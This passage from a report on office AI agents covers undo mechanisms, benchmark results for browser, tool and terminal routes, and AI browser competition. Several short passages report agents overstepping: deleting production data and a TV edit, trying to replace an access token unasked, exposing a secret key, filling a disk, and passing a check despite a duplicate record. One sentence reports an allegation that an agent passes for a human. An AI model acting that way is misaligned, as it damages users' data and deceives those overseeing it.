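The simplest protection is to give the agent a copy and keep the original somewhere it cannot reach. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files. Where a backup is stored matters as much as having one. Claude could not reach Baude's earlier versions, but the call that deleted PocketOS's data also made its ordinary backups unavailable. Railway still warns customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the database's contents separately.

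Coding agents have their own undo function. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints, for about 30 days by default. But Anthropic notes that these cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent runs a script that rewrites 200 spreadsheets, rewinding to an earlier checkpoint restores none of them. The checkpoints also exclude most edits by subagents, the helper agents that handle parts of a job for Claude.

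Programmers usually have a second safeguard in version control, most often Git, which records the state of a project each time they save a version. OpenAI's Codex relies on this, so it recommends read-only access in folders without version control and, where Git is present, stops the agent from writing to Git's own records by default. Few accounts departments use Git, but the version history in a file-storage service can do a similar job if it covers the folder and goes back far enough.

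Previews let users check changes before they take effect. Railway's dashboard can collect several changes, show what each would alter and wait for the user to apply them. Services can also delay permanent deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS accident, announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard.

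| Action | Way back | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code edits a file with its own tool | Rewind to an earlier prompt | The snapshot has expired |
| A script rewrites a folder of files | Version history or a separate backup | Neither existed before the script ran |
| The agent imports 200 draft invoices | Delete the drafts | Somebody has already approved and paid some |
| The agent deletes a Railway volume | Undo the deletion within 48 hours | Nobody notices in time |
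| The agent emails a supplier | Send a correction | The supplier has read or acted on the first email |

If the company restores Monday's copy of the database on Wednesday, it loses two days of genuine entries unless someone re-enters them. Restoring the data also does not give customers back the hours they spent without the service. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. The show could not air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

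Actions are hardest to undo once they leave the company's own systems. Anthropic states that Claude Code cannot create checkpoints for actions on remote databases, APIs or deployments, so whether they can be reversed depends on the remote service. A bank may recall a payment and a supplier may agree to return one, but the company cannot count on either. In the invoice job, the clerk therefore has to find swapped columns or a wrong supplier while the invoices are still drafts.

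## Success rates and costs of the different routes

To compare the routes fairly, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks and change only its means of access. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) did this on three business platforms in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. ServiceNow, made by the researchers' employer, handles requests to a company's IT department, GitLab manages software projects, and ERPNext covers accounting, purchasing and stock. ERPNext is the closest of the three to the purchasing system in the invoice job.

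### The same 729 tasks by three routes

The test had 330 tasks on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext. Typical tasks were to create a record, filter a list or order an item from a catalogue. Some required several steps that depended on each other. The agent received a written instruction but no link to the right page. The researchers reset the platform before each task. When the agent finished, a program checked whether the platform was in the requested state or, for questions, whether the agent's answer was right.

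They built three agents. The browser agent read page structure and screenshots and had 21 tools for operating a page. The second agent could call only prepared tools, from MCP servers that other people had already published. These servers offered 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. The terminal agent had a command line and a folder, and wrote its own requests to each platform's API. All three ran on four models from early 2026, with these success rates and average model costs per task:

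| Model | Browser | Prepared tools | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The standard error of each success rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the browser and the terminal tied for three of the four models. But the browser agent cost two to eight times as much as the terminal agent, because it had to process long page descriptions and images at every step. It was also slower. With Opus 4.6, the average task took 114 seconds in the browser and 77 in the terminal.

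The prepared tools did badly mainly because they did not cover many of the tasks. The server had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, including every catalogue order. On the 444 tasks that all three agents could in principle do, the agents using prepared tools completed 52% to 60%, compared with 70% to 79% for the other two routes. Many of the remaining failures came from tools that accepted only some of the fields in the API. In the invoice job, a "create invoice" tool without a cost-centre field would fail on every invoice that needs one.

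Bechard and colleagues then tested a fourth agent, which had no command line or folder, only a general tool that could send any request to the platform's API. With Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 79.2% of tasks at $0.25 per task, matching the terminal agent's success rate at about a fifth of the cost. The paper's title therefore overstates the terminal's importance on these tasks, since most of the terminal agent's advantage over the prepared tools came from unrestricted access to the API. An MCP server could offer such a general tool too. The researchers still expect the terminal to be better for bulk work, because one script can update hundreds of records while the general tool needs a separate call for each, but their tasks were too small to test this.

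### When the API is missing or incomplete

Using the terminal makes sense only when a stable API covers the task. All three platforms have stable APIs, and the researchers had credentials for them, but the terminal agent still could not do some tasks. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but this depends on cookies in the browser session. The terminal agent failed all 40 attempts at this task, while the browser agent succeeded in 95%. ServiceNow's public API also has no equivalent to its drag-and-drop editor for designing workflows.

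An agent with both routes could in theory choose the better one for each task. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing correctly would have given a success rate of 89.1%. But when Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet both routes, it reached only 72.1%, no better than with either alone. It made 82% of its calls through the browser, and on filtering tasks it often made 30 to 50 browser calls to filter a list that the terminal agent could filter with a few requests. Opus 4.6 chose better and reached 83.0%, the best result on ServiceNow, at $2.57 per task, compared with $4.21 for the browser alone.

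A company that has only a login, as with an insurer's portal or a supplier's website, can't use the cheaper terminal route. It can use a browser agent, import files if the portal allows it, or leave the work to a clerk. The choice of model matters more with a browser agent, because small models' success rates fall the most in the browser. Gemma-4-31B, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded on 46.1% of tasks through the terminal but only 25.0% through the browser. This drop would be a particular problem for a company that wants to keep its data in-house by running a small model on its own computers.

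### Desktop tasks

OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on a complete desktop, usually running Linux. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task consists of an instruction, a saved state of a virtual computer with certain files and applications open, and a script that inspects the computer at the end. In a spreadsheet task, for instance, the script might open the saved file and compare its cells with the expected values. The agent passes only if the script confirms the result, regardless of the method the agent used.

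*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that people completed 72.36% of the 369 tasks in the original OSWorld evaluation, while the best model completed 12.24%. Agents have since passed the human figure on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. Steel lists 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, a score taken from Anthropic's system card, the company's report on its tests of the model. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking, showed another company's agent in first place with 90.2%.

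These tasks are short, though. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and few involve more than two applications. The score also doesn't measure speed. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents took longer than people on the same tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the earlier tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among the receipts, and tracing the purchases through an email account and a bank account. A new email arrives during the work and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask the simulated user about it.

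Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, which are used to calculate two scores. The partial score is the average share of credit earned, and the strict score is the share of tasks with every checkpoint met. An expense claim with one wrong amount could earn most of the partial credit even though an accounts department could reject it.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, scoring 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5% at about $25 per task. By September, Anthropic had reported 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial for Claude Fable 5.1 in its system card. Anthropic used a later release of the tasks and made further corrections, so these results are not directly comparable with those from June. Anthropic also retested Fable 5 under the new conditions, where it scored 36.1% and 72.9%.

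Other developers' results are in the same range. Steel lists partial scores of 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 66.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark's strict score was 32.0%. OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that run offline, and Google reported the best of three runs. Small differences between these scores therefore mean little.

OSWorld 2.0 leaves out some of the difficulties of real websites. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of the email, banking and business sites, so their layouts never change and they never block automated visitors. The scores also reflect more than clicking, because the agents observed the desktop through screenshots but could also open a terminal on it. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API calls and file operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface.

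### Business workflows

Zapier's AutomationBench places the agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, including customer records, Slack and Google Workspace. Given one instruction, the agent has to find the right API operations, make dozens of dependent calls, obey the company's policy documents and ignore planted distractions. It passes only if every condition is met at the end.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 passed 31.4% of the tasks in Zapier's private test set and Opus 5 passed 26.9%. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives much higher figures from November, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The November figures come from Anthropic's own tests, so different conditions may explain part of the rise.

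AutomationBench gives agents API access, as Bechard and colleagues' study did, but newer models score far lower on it than older models did in the study. This is probably because most of the study's tasks needed only a few calls to one platform, while in AutomationBench's tasks the agent must work out what company policy requires across several applications. AutomationBench doesn't test whether an agent can operate a screen or handle software that has no API.

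Toolathlon-Verified tests agents with prepared tools, supplying more than 600 for 32 applications. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts, about twice the rate that Bechard and colleagues found for prepared tools. The model is newer, but the benchmark also includes only tasks that the supplied tools can do. Its score therefore does not reflect the effect of missing tools, which caused most of the failures on ServiceNow.

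### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, every step has to be right, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ.

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about two in five such tasks fail. At 99.9% per step, the probability of success is 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it made one call at a time. Over 318 steps, the same two per-step rates give task success rates of about 4% and 73%.

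Real results also fall with length. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But the formula is a poor guide to the exact rate, partly because agents can repair mistakes. If a step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, then

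P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 50-step task 61% of the time. If it repairs half its errors, it succeeds 78% of the time. If it repairs 90% of them, it succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

Agents are more likely to repair errors they can see. In Bechard and colleagues' test, platforms rejected 31% of the terminal agent's attempted changes, usually with an error message. Sonnet 4.6 encountered errors about as often in the ServiceNow tasks it completed as in those it failed, so it generally recovered from them. But a plausible wrong value produces no error message. On OSWorld 2.0, agents dropped instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their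 effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but one misunderstanding can cause many. If an agent processes 200 invoices with an average error rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and most runs contain a few mistakes. If instead the only possible error is confusing the due date with the invoice date, and the agent does this on every invoice in 1% of runs and never in the others, the average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of runs are perfect.

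Repeated tests show the same clustering. Anthropic ran each Toolathlon task three times, and Fable 5.1 succeeded on 77.8% of attempts on average. It succeeded all three times on 73.1% of tasks and at least once on 81.5%. If every attempt had an independent 77.8% chance of success, those figures would be 47% and 99%. The model mostly failed the same tasks each time, so simply running a failed task again would seldom have helped.

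A company with a recurring job needs the agent to handle every case, including records it has not seen before. Each type of ServiceNow task had ten variations, which used different records and values for the same operation. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 78.7% of the variations but got all ten right in only 40.6% of the types. With Sonnet 4.6, it got all ten right in 9.1% of the types. Bechard and colleagues point out that an automation that works four times in five still needs supervision.

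### Choosing a route

The price of running the model is only part of the cost, since somebody has to check the work and redo what failed. For one invoice, the expected cost is roughly

run + check + (1 − P) × manual entry.

Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and needs three minutes to enter an invoice or one minute to check it. Manual entry then costs $1.50 and a check $0.50. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average ERPNext task cost $1.13 in the browser and succeeded 65.2% of the time. Through the terminal it cost $0.10 and succeeded 73.9% of the time. If entering an invoice resembles the average ERPNext task, the expected costs are:

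| Route | Run | Check | Redo failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | – | – | – | $1.50 |
| Browser agent | $1.13 | $0.50 | $0.52 | $2.15 |
| Terminal agent | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.39 | $0.99 |

The clerk's times and wage are assumptions, and newer models will have changed the other figures. But the example shows why using a browser agent can cost more than having the clerk do the work herself, even when the model costs less than her time. Once a run costs ten cents, a cheaper model saves almost nothing. Fewer failures and quicker checks save more, so agents are better suited to work that a script can check in bulk, such as comparing 200 totals.

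If a company has a suitable API and a credential for it, the evidence favours calling the API directly and using the browser only for the few operations the API lacks. Prepared tools are a good choice if they cover the whole job, but the company should first check that they do, down to the individual fields. The browser makes most sense for portals that can't be accessed any other way, especially if the tasks are short and the results are easy to check.

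Recurring jobs can also become cheaper if the agent saves notes on what worked. When Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent with Sonnet 4.6 do this, its average cost on ServiceNow fell from $0.78 to $0.44 per task, and its success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points.

### Passing a test and working unsupervised

Most of these tests check whether the agent did what the instruction asked, so they can miss anything else it did. In one ServiceNow task, the terminal agent created two problem records when the instruction asked for one, and it still passed because the checking program looked only for a matching record. The same error in the invoice job would create a duplicate invoice.

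Bechard and colleagues reviewed every request from the terminal and prepared-tool agents that could have changed data. Unrequested changes were rare. In tasks that only required finding information, the terminal agent changed data in 9 of 465 cases. One of these tasks was to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token. Replacing it could have cut off anyone still using the old one. The researchers could not audit the browser agent this way, because a click that submits a form looks the same in its logs as a click that opens a menu.

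XLANG Lab added checks for harmful side effects to some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab as instructed, which exposed a secret API key in one of the files. Another found that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

AutomationBench includes checks that nothing else has changed, but its score only counts passes and failures, so an unsaved invoice and a deleted supplier list each count as one failed task. Bechard and colleagues say their results are evidence about capability and cost, and do not establish that terminal agents are ready to run unsupervised on live systems.

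## Why AI developers want their own browser and desktop software

An agent can work in another company's browser, and where a good API exists, it can often do the task without a browser at lower cost. Yet Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a browser of some kind since July 2025, and Google has built its Gemini models into Chrome. Most of their reasons concern control of the program the agent works in, because the program's owner influences what the agent can see, which accounts it can use and which services it opens.

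### Who owns what in late 2026

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its browser Comet in July 2025, at first only to invited users and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A month later it offered $34.5 billion in cash for Chrome. Smith (2025) explains in *Is Perplexity the next Google?* that Google had not asked for offers, but it had lost an antitrust case and a US judge was considering whether to make it sell the browser. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, decided not to order a sale, and Google still owns Chrome.

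OpenAI has merged Atlas, which it launched only for Macs, into the ChatGPT desktop app. The app runs on macOS and Windows, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. Perplexity still offers Comet but has raised the price of its main feature, the agent's control of the browser. In September 2026 it began requiring what it calls Computer credits for this feature, which angered existing Pro subscribers, as Cubbins (2026) reports in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

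Chrome's "auto browse" feature carries out multi-step tasks, such as filling in a long form. At first it required one of Google's two most expensive AI plans. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google extended it to the AI Plus plan on 3 December 2026, but only in the United States and India. Google sells that plan in more than 160 countries. Chrome's huge audience is therefore a poor guide to how many people can use its agent, let alone how many do.

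### Reaching users without a rival's permission

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explained in spring 2025 why the company wanted its own browser. On phones, Apple and Google control the operating system, and an outside app can open another app but cannot easily get information from it. In an example Siegler quotes in *Can the Web Browser Be the Disruptor Yet Again?*, Srinivas said Perplexity's app could not compare Uber and Lyft prices and choose the better ride. A browser can open both services in hidden tabs, where the user is already signed in, and read the prices from the pages. Perplexity needs no API from either company, though either may object to the visits.

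The commentator M.G. Siegler used similar reasoning to infer OpenAI's interests. After trying Operator, he concluded that AI companies should not rely on software from Google, which competes with them. A Chrome extension depends on the functions Google offers to extensions and on the rules of Google's extension store. Google can also give Gemini a more prominent place on the screen than any extension gets. OpenAI evidently considers the risk tolerable, since it now directs people who want to stay in Chrome to its own extension.

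OpenAI already has direct access to its users. EMARKETER's *Agentic AI browsers face a towering barrier to entry* cites an estimate that people with ChatGPT on their phones open the app 7.8 times a day, more often than the leading browsers. A browser would extend that access to the hours they spend in other companies' software, where most office work takes place.

### Context and signed-in accounts

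Srinivas explained the rest of Perplexity's case in a July 2025 interview with Heath on The Verge's podcast Decoder, *Perplexity’s CEO on why the browser is AI’s killer app*. He argued that to finish a job, an agent needs information from the user's applications and the ability to act in them. The user should not have to sign in repeatedly, and should be able to take over when the agent fails. A browser meets these conditions because the user and the agent can work on the same page with the same login. He wanted to avoid the alternative, a set of virtual servers holding everyone's logins.

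Suppose the clerk has a supplier's portal, an email about a disputed amount and the purchasing form open in three tabs. An assistant in the browser can compare all three, whereas she would have to copy the text into a chatbot in a separate window. Gemini in Chrome can draw on up to ten open tabs, according to Rijo's *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (2026). Some products also keep context from one day to the next. Atlas launched with "browser memories", which let ChatGPT remember details from earlier browsing (iClarified, *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT Atlas,' Its New AI-Powered Browser for Mac*, 2025). Since October 2026, Chrome has been able to fill in forms using Gemini and the user's personal data (Li, *Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill*, 2026).

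The assistant's use of context was also the first part to work. Srinivas told Heath that most people used Comet's assistant in a side panel, to ask about the page they were viewing or do something with it. Comet was less dependable on longer jobs. When Heath asked for a list of his followers on X who worked at Meta, it found only one, though he knew there were many more.

A new browser has no sessions or history, so its maker has to bring them over from the user's old browser. Comet users could import their data and extensions from Chrome with one click. Srinivas described this as onboarding the AI as well as the person, because the agent could then act in every account the user had open. Atlas users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

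Google can skip this step. With the user's permission, its agent Gemini Spark can use the accounts they are signed in to in Chrome and the credentials saved there (Sood (2026), *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). For someone who has used Chrome for ten years, these may cover most of their online work.

Controlling sign-in could also be commercially valuable. The research firm Forrester inferred in *Don't Call It A Browser War* that OpenAI could bring shopping by agents close to reality if Atlas handled authentication. An agent that can prove whose account it is using can complete a purchase, and the company that provides the sign-in is well placed to charge the shop for the sale.

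The same reasoning applies to desktop programs such as the ChatGPT app, which work with files and other applications, but the company that owns the operating system is still in a stronger position. On a Mac, the user has to grant an outside program special permissions before it can view the screen and click in other applications. Microsoft, which owns Windows, could build a separate account for agents into the system. Srinivas acknowledged this limit when he called the operating system "the ultimate game".

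### Technical hooks and rules at the moment of a click

An extension can use only the functions that a browser opens to extensions, while a browser's maker can change the browser itself. OpenAI has given this reason, and its signed-out agent sessions are another example besides the pasted-in menus described earlier. Atlas could run several of these sessions at once, each in its own tab with its own temporary storage. Rockot and Goodger explain that they did not want to reuse the browser's private mode for this because information could have leaked from the user's own private session. Atlas also had internal connections to bookmarks, downloads and autofill.

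The same control helps with security. The browser carries out each click, so it can block one or hold it until the user agrees. It also has access to the page's real address and the browser profile in use, which a model working from a screenshot has to infer. OpenAI could enforce Atlas's rule that an agent's keystrokes go only to the web page in the browser's own code, regardless of the model's output. Google builds confirmation prompts for some sensitive actions into Chrome. An extension can also read a page's address and pause before clicking, so owning the browser is less of an advantage for security than for menus or storage.

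Comet may have used this depth less than Perplexity's arguments suggest. Two Californian users sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026. Their complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), describes Comet as Chromium, the open-source code underlying Chrome, with a set of extensions that install automatically and that Perplexity can update without any action by the user. If that description is accurate, Perplexity used much the same mechanism as a Chrome add-on. Owning the browser gave every user the extensions from the start and let Perplexity alone decide when to change them.

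### Feedback and default services

When an agent does a job in its developer's own browser, the developer can record the instruction, the agent's steps, any point where the user took over, and the result. If users took over a thousand times on the same supplier portal, the developer could use those records to decide which form to work on first. With permission, the developer could also train a model on the records.

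Both companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI says it is using what it learned from Atlas to improve the browser in ChatGPT, including how it handles tabs, downloads, navigation and logins. This statement is about product feedback, not model training. Srinivas mentioned fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, and gave shopping on Amazon as a task Perplexity might want to improve. He added that the company would not need to look at prompts from users who had opted out of having them retained. Forrester inferred that Atlas would let OpenAI track what people did outside ChatGPT. None of them said how much better an agent becomes as a result, and the developer of an extension can collect much of the same feedback.

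The company that makes a browser chooses what users see when they open it. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren't Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) observed that Atlas and Comet made their assistants the default, as older browsers do with search engines. Default placement can be valuable. Evidence in the Google antitrust case showed that Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default.

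A default agent can influence which service people use, as well as which ones they find. Someone who searches for a taxi still chooses one from the results, but if she tells an agent to get her a ride, the agent may choose the company, and the agent's developer can influence that choice. Srinivas presented the taxi comparison as a benefit to users, which it is as long as the agent compares prices on their behalf. He also expected answers to questions to become a commodity and wanted Perplexity's next advantage to come from performing actions. A developer could also sell or exploit the choice of service, though this is an inference from what happened in search.

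### The limits of owning a browser

Atlas and Comet were meant to reduce their makers' dependence on Google, yet both are built on Chromium, which Google maintains. Srinivas used Chromium because it was fast and secure, Perplexity could easily hire people who knew it, and users could keep a familiar layout and their existing extensions. Its licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so Google could not simply take it away from Perplexity. But Google does much of the work on new versions, and every other browser maker that uses Chromium has to fit its own changes to them.

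OpenAI designed Atlas around this problem. Rockot and Goodger made few changes to Chromium so that OpenAI could adopt new versions quickly. They also ran Chromium separately from the rest of the app, so that Atlas would stay open if Chromium crashed. These measures reduced the work, but OpenAI's closing notice still advised people to leave Atlas, partly because browsers need continual security maintenance.

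Owners of operating systems have another advantage because they choose the browser that comes with the device. This advantage varies greatly between phones and computers, as figures in TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) illustrate. The figures come from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and cover visits it attributes to people in mid-2026.

| System | Browser that comes with it | Its share | Chrome's share |
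|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Usually Chrome | 93% | 93% |
| iPhone and iPad | Safari | 74% | 25% |
| Windows | Edge | 20% | 69% |
| Mac | Safari | 35% | 58% |

On computers, where most office work takes place, most traffic comes from a browser that somebody chose to install. This is encouraging for a newcomer, but Chrome's success is hard to copy. Forrester points out that Google promoted Chrome to its search engine's huge audience. OpenAI could promote Atlas to ChatGPT's users, but it already had them. Atlas's agent mode also required a subscription, and in Forrester's survey, only 20% of American adults who used AI tools for personal purposes paid for any.

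Chrome's share of desktop traffic was 67.7% in the third quarter of 2025, before Atlas appeared, and 67.9% a year later. Across all devices, Edge was the only one of Chrome's main rivals to gain. These figures may miss people who switched to Atlas or Comet, because a Chromium browser can identify itself to websites as Chrome. Cloudflare's *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* lists small browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave but not Atlas or Comet, so Cloudflare may have counted Atlas and Comet users as Chrome users. Amazon alleges, in a complaint that Educated Guesswork quotes, that Comet's agent passes for a person using Chrome. Chrome's steady share could therefore mean that very few people switched, or that a modest number did and were still counted as Chrome users.

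OpenAI's decision to end Atlas is better evidence. Its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had already said that the company was doubling down on its successful products, as Neowin reports in *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex*. She wrote in an internal memo that fragmentation was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. Other developers had trouble with quality too. Bloomberg's reporters tested the new browsers for a month in late 2025 and found occasional bugs and failures on seemingly simple requests.

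### A browser for the agent or for the user

Bonifacic (2026) argues in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* that OpenAI changed its browser strategy without giving up on the browser market. The change makes sense because a browser that mainly serves the agent can still provide some of the advantages discussed above, even if people don't use it all day.

| Advantage | Basis for the claim | What the developer needs |
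|---|---|---|
| Direct access to users | Stated by Perplexity, inferred for OpenAI by Siegler | A program people open often, which can be an app |
| Context from open pages | Stated by Perplexity | The user's everyday browser, or an extension in it |
| Existing sign-ins | Stated by Perplexity | The same, unless the user signs in again |
| Technical hooks | Stated by OpenAI | Any browser the developer controls |
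| Feedback | Stated in part by OpenAI and Perplexity, taken further by Forrester | Any product in which the agent works |
| Choice of default services | Inferred from the search market | A program where people start their tasks |
| Security rules at each action | Stated by OpenAI | Any browser the developer controls |

A browser inside the ChatGPT app gives OpenAI the technical hooks and lets it enforce its own rules. The Chrome extension gives ChatGPT access to open pages and existing sign-ins, and lets people keep their current browser, as 9to5Mac notes in *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. Anthropic has the same combination in Cowork's built-in browser and Claude in Chrome. Both companies give up the start page and the constant presence that Google has in Chrome.

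An agent that can call an API directly doesn't need a browser. If more software owners offered complete APIs and allowed outside agents to use them, a browser would be less valuable to AI developers.

### Favouring the owner's services

The main competition concern is that the owner of this layer can favour its other products, which economists call self-preferencing. It could do this without blocking rivals. If the clerk asks for a spreadsheet of the month's invoices, an agent from Google might create a Google Sheet and one from Microsoft an Excel file. The owner could also connect its own calendar first, give a rival's service fewer functions, or reserve the best position on the screen for its own assistant. Each choice might be reasonable on its own, and few users would notice any of them.

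Chrome already has close connections to Google's other services that could let Google favor them. Gemini in Chrome can bring in information from Google Calendar and the note-taking app Google Keep while the user stays on a page, according to Sood's *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (2026). Many users will find that convenient, and it does not show that Google treats other calendars worse. Showing that would require checking whether a competing calendar could get the same access on the same terms, and which calendar the agent chose when the user named neither.

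Gemini can summarise a shop's product page and reviews in Chrome's side panel, and the shop does not learn what the customer asked. Rijo also worries that Google would then know more than the shop about why a customer hesitated, while selling advertising to the shop's competitors.

Srinivas argued that Perplexity's incentives were better than Google's. He told Heath that Google earns more when people stay longer and see advertisements, whereas Comet was meant to save them time. That difference depends on how Perplexity makes its money, however, and Siegler notes that in another interview Srinivas suggested a browser would let Perplexity build detailed user profiles and so show better advertisements. A small company can have the same conflict of interest as Google, although it has far less power to impose the result on anyone.

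Users can respond by switching, and the figures for Windows and the Mac show that many people replace the browser they were given. Requiring platforms to offer a choice may achieve less. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users choose a default browser, but Forrester saw no significant effect on Chrome's user base by October 2025. Switching away from an agent could be harder than changing browsers. When Atlas closed, its users could move their bookmarks in a file, but there is no equally simple way to move an agent's memory of how a company codes its invoices.

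American authorities have dealt with part of the problem. The Department of Justice wanted Google to sell Chrome. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale, but he barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome or the Gemini app. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. His order makes it easier for a phone maker to install a rival assistant alongside Gemini, but Google can still build Gemini into Chrome and has continued to do so.

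### Seeing a company's work across applications

The vendor of a purchasing system can see what happens in that system, but normally not the email in which a supplier agreed to a discount, the competing quote in another tab or the payment at the bank. An agent that handles the whole job may read all of these. The agent's developer could learn which software a company's staff use, how long each task takes and where they give up. This would be valuable market research for a developer that also sells office software or wants to.

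How much of this information reaches the developer depends on the product's design. Srinivas said that in Comet everything could stay on the user's computer, but also that the most capable models run on servers. These statements are consistent only if, as with Atlas, logins stay on the computer while the pages needed for a request go to the model. Srinivas said the agent looked at a user's Amazon orders only when a prompt called for them, and that Perplexity did not store the full order history.

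The lawsuit against Perplexity alleges that Comet did not fully keep to such limits. According to the complaint, the browser sent Perplexity the full address of every page the two users visited, along with device and visitor identifiers, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. This allegedly happened before they opened the assistant. Addresses can be revealing because they often contain search terms and may include a customer or invoice number. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, also sees the central issue as whether that setting worked. No court has tested the claims, and the complaint does not give Perplexity's side.

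Business accounts usually come with stronger promises about data. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, it promised not to train its models on customers' business data. That promise covers only training, so a company still has to find out what the developer stores, for how long, and whether it analyses usage patterns for other purposes. The contract also covers only work done through the company's account. If the clerk installs a consumer browser and signs in with her personal subscription, the purchasing system's pages may go to the same developer on different terms.

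A company could also divide the work, using one developer's model for invoices and another's for customer records, so that neither sees everything. Each agent would then have less context, which was one of the main reasons for putting an agent in the browser.

Open protocols make such a division easier. A company can change agents without rebuilding its MCP connections, and Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. Srinivas told Heath that MCP would matter over the following five years, but he did not want to wait for it and thought passing login tokens between servers was still risky. A more lasting problem is that a company still has to let an agent into the browser for any task the prepared tools cannot do. Even with open protocols, the agent's maker chooses the default, and software owners such as SAP and Salesforce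 set their own rules for which agents may connect.

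## How software owners admit, charge or refuse outside agents

The owner of an application can respond to outside agents through technical access controls, contracts and prices, and the courts. Most owners need more than one of these, because a contract is of little use against an agent the owner cannot detect, and a technical block is easier to defend if the customer has accepted terms that allow it.

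### Opening and blocking technical access

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, has opened its functions to outside agents under the name Headless 360. Headless software runs without a graphical interface, so agents can use these functions without opening Salesforce's screens. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* reports that ServiceNow is similarly open. A guest article, SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026), focuses on how Salesforce can grow beyond its own interface. Opening these functions to agents makes sense if customers will still need Salesforce's data and business rules when agents use the software for them.

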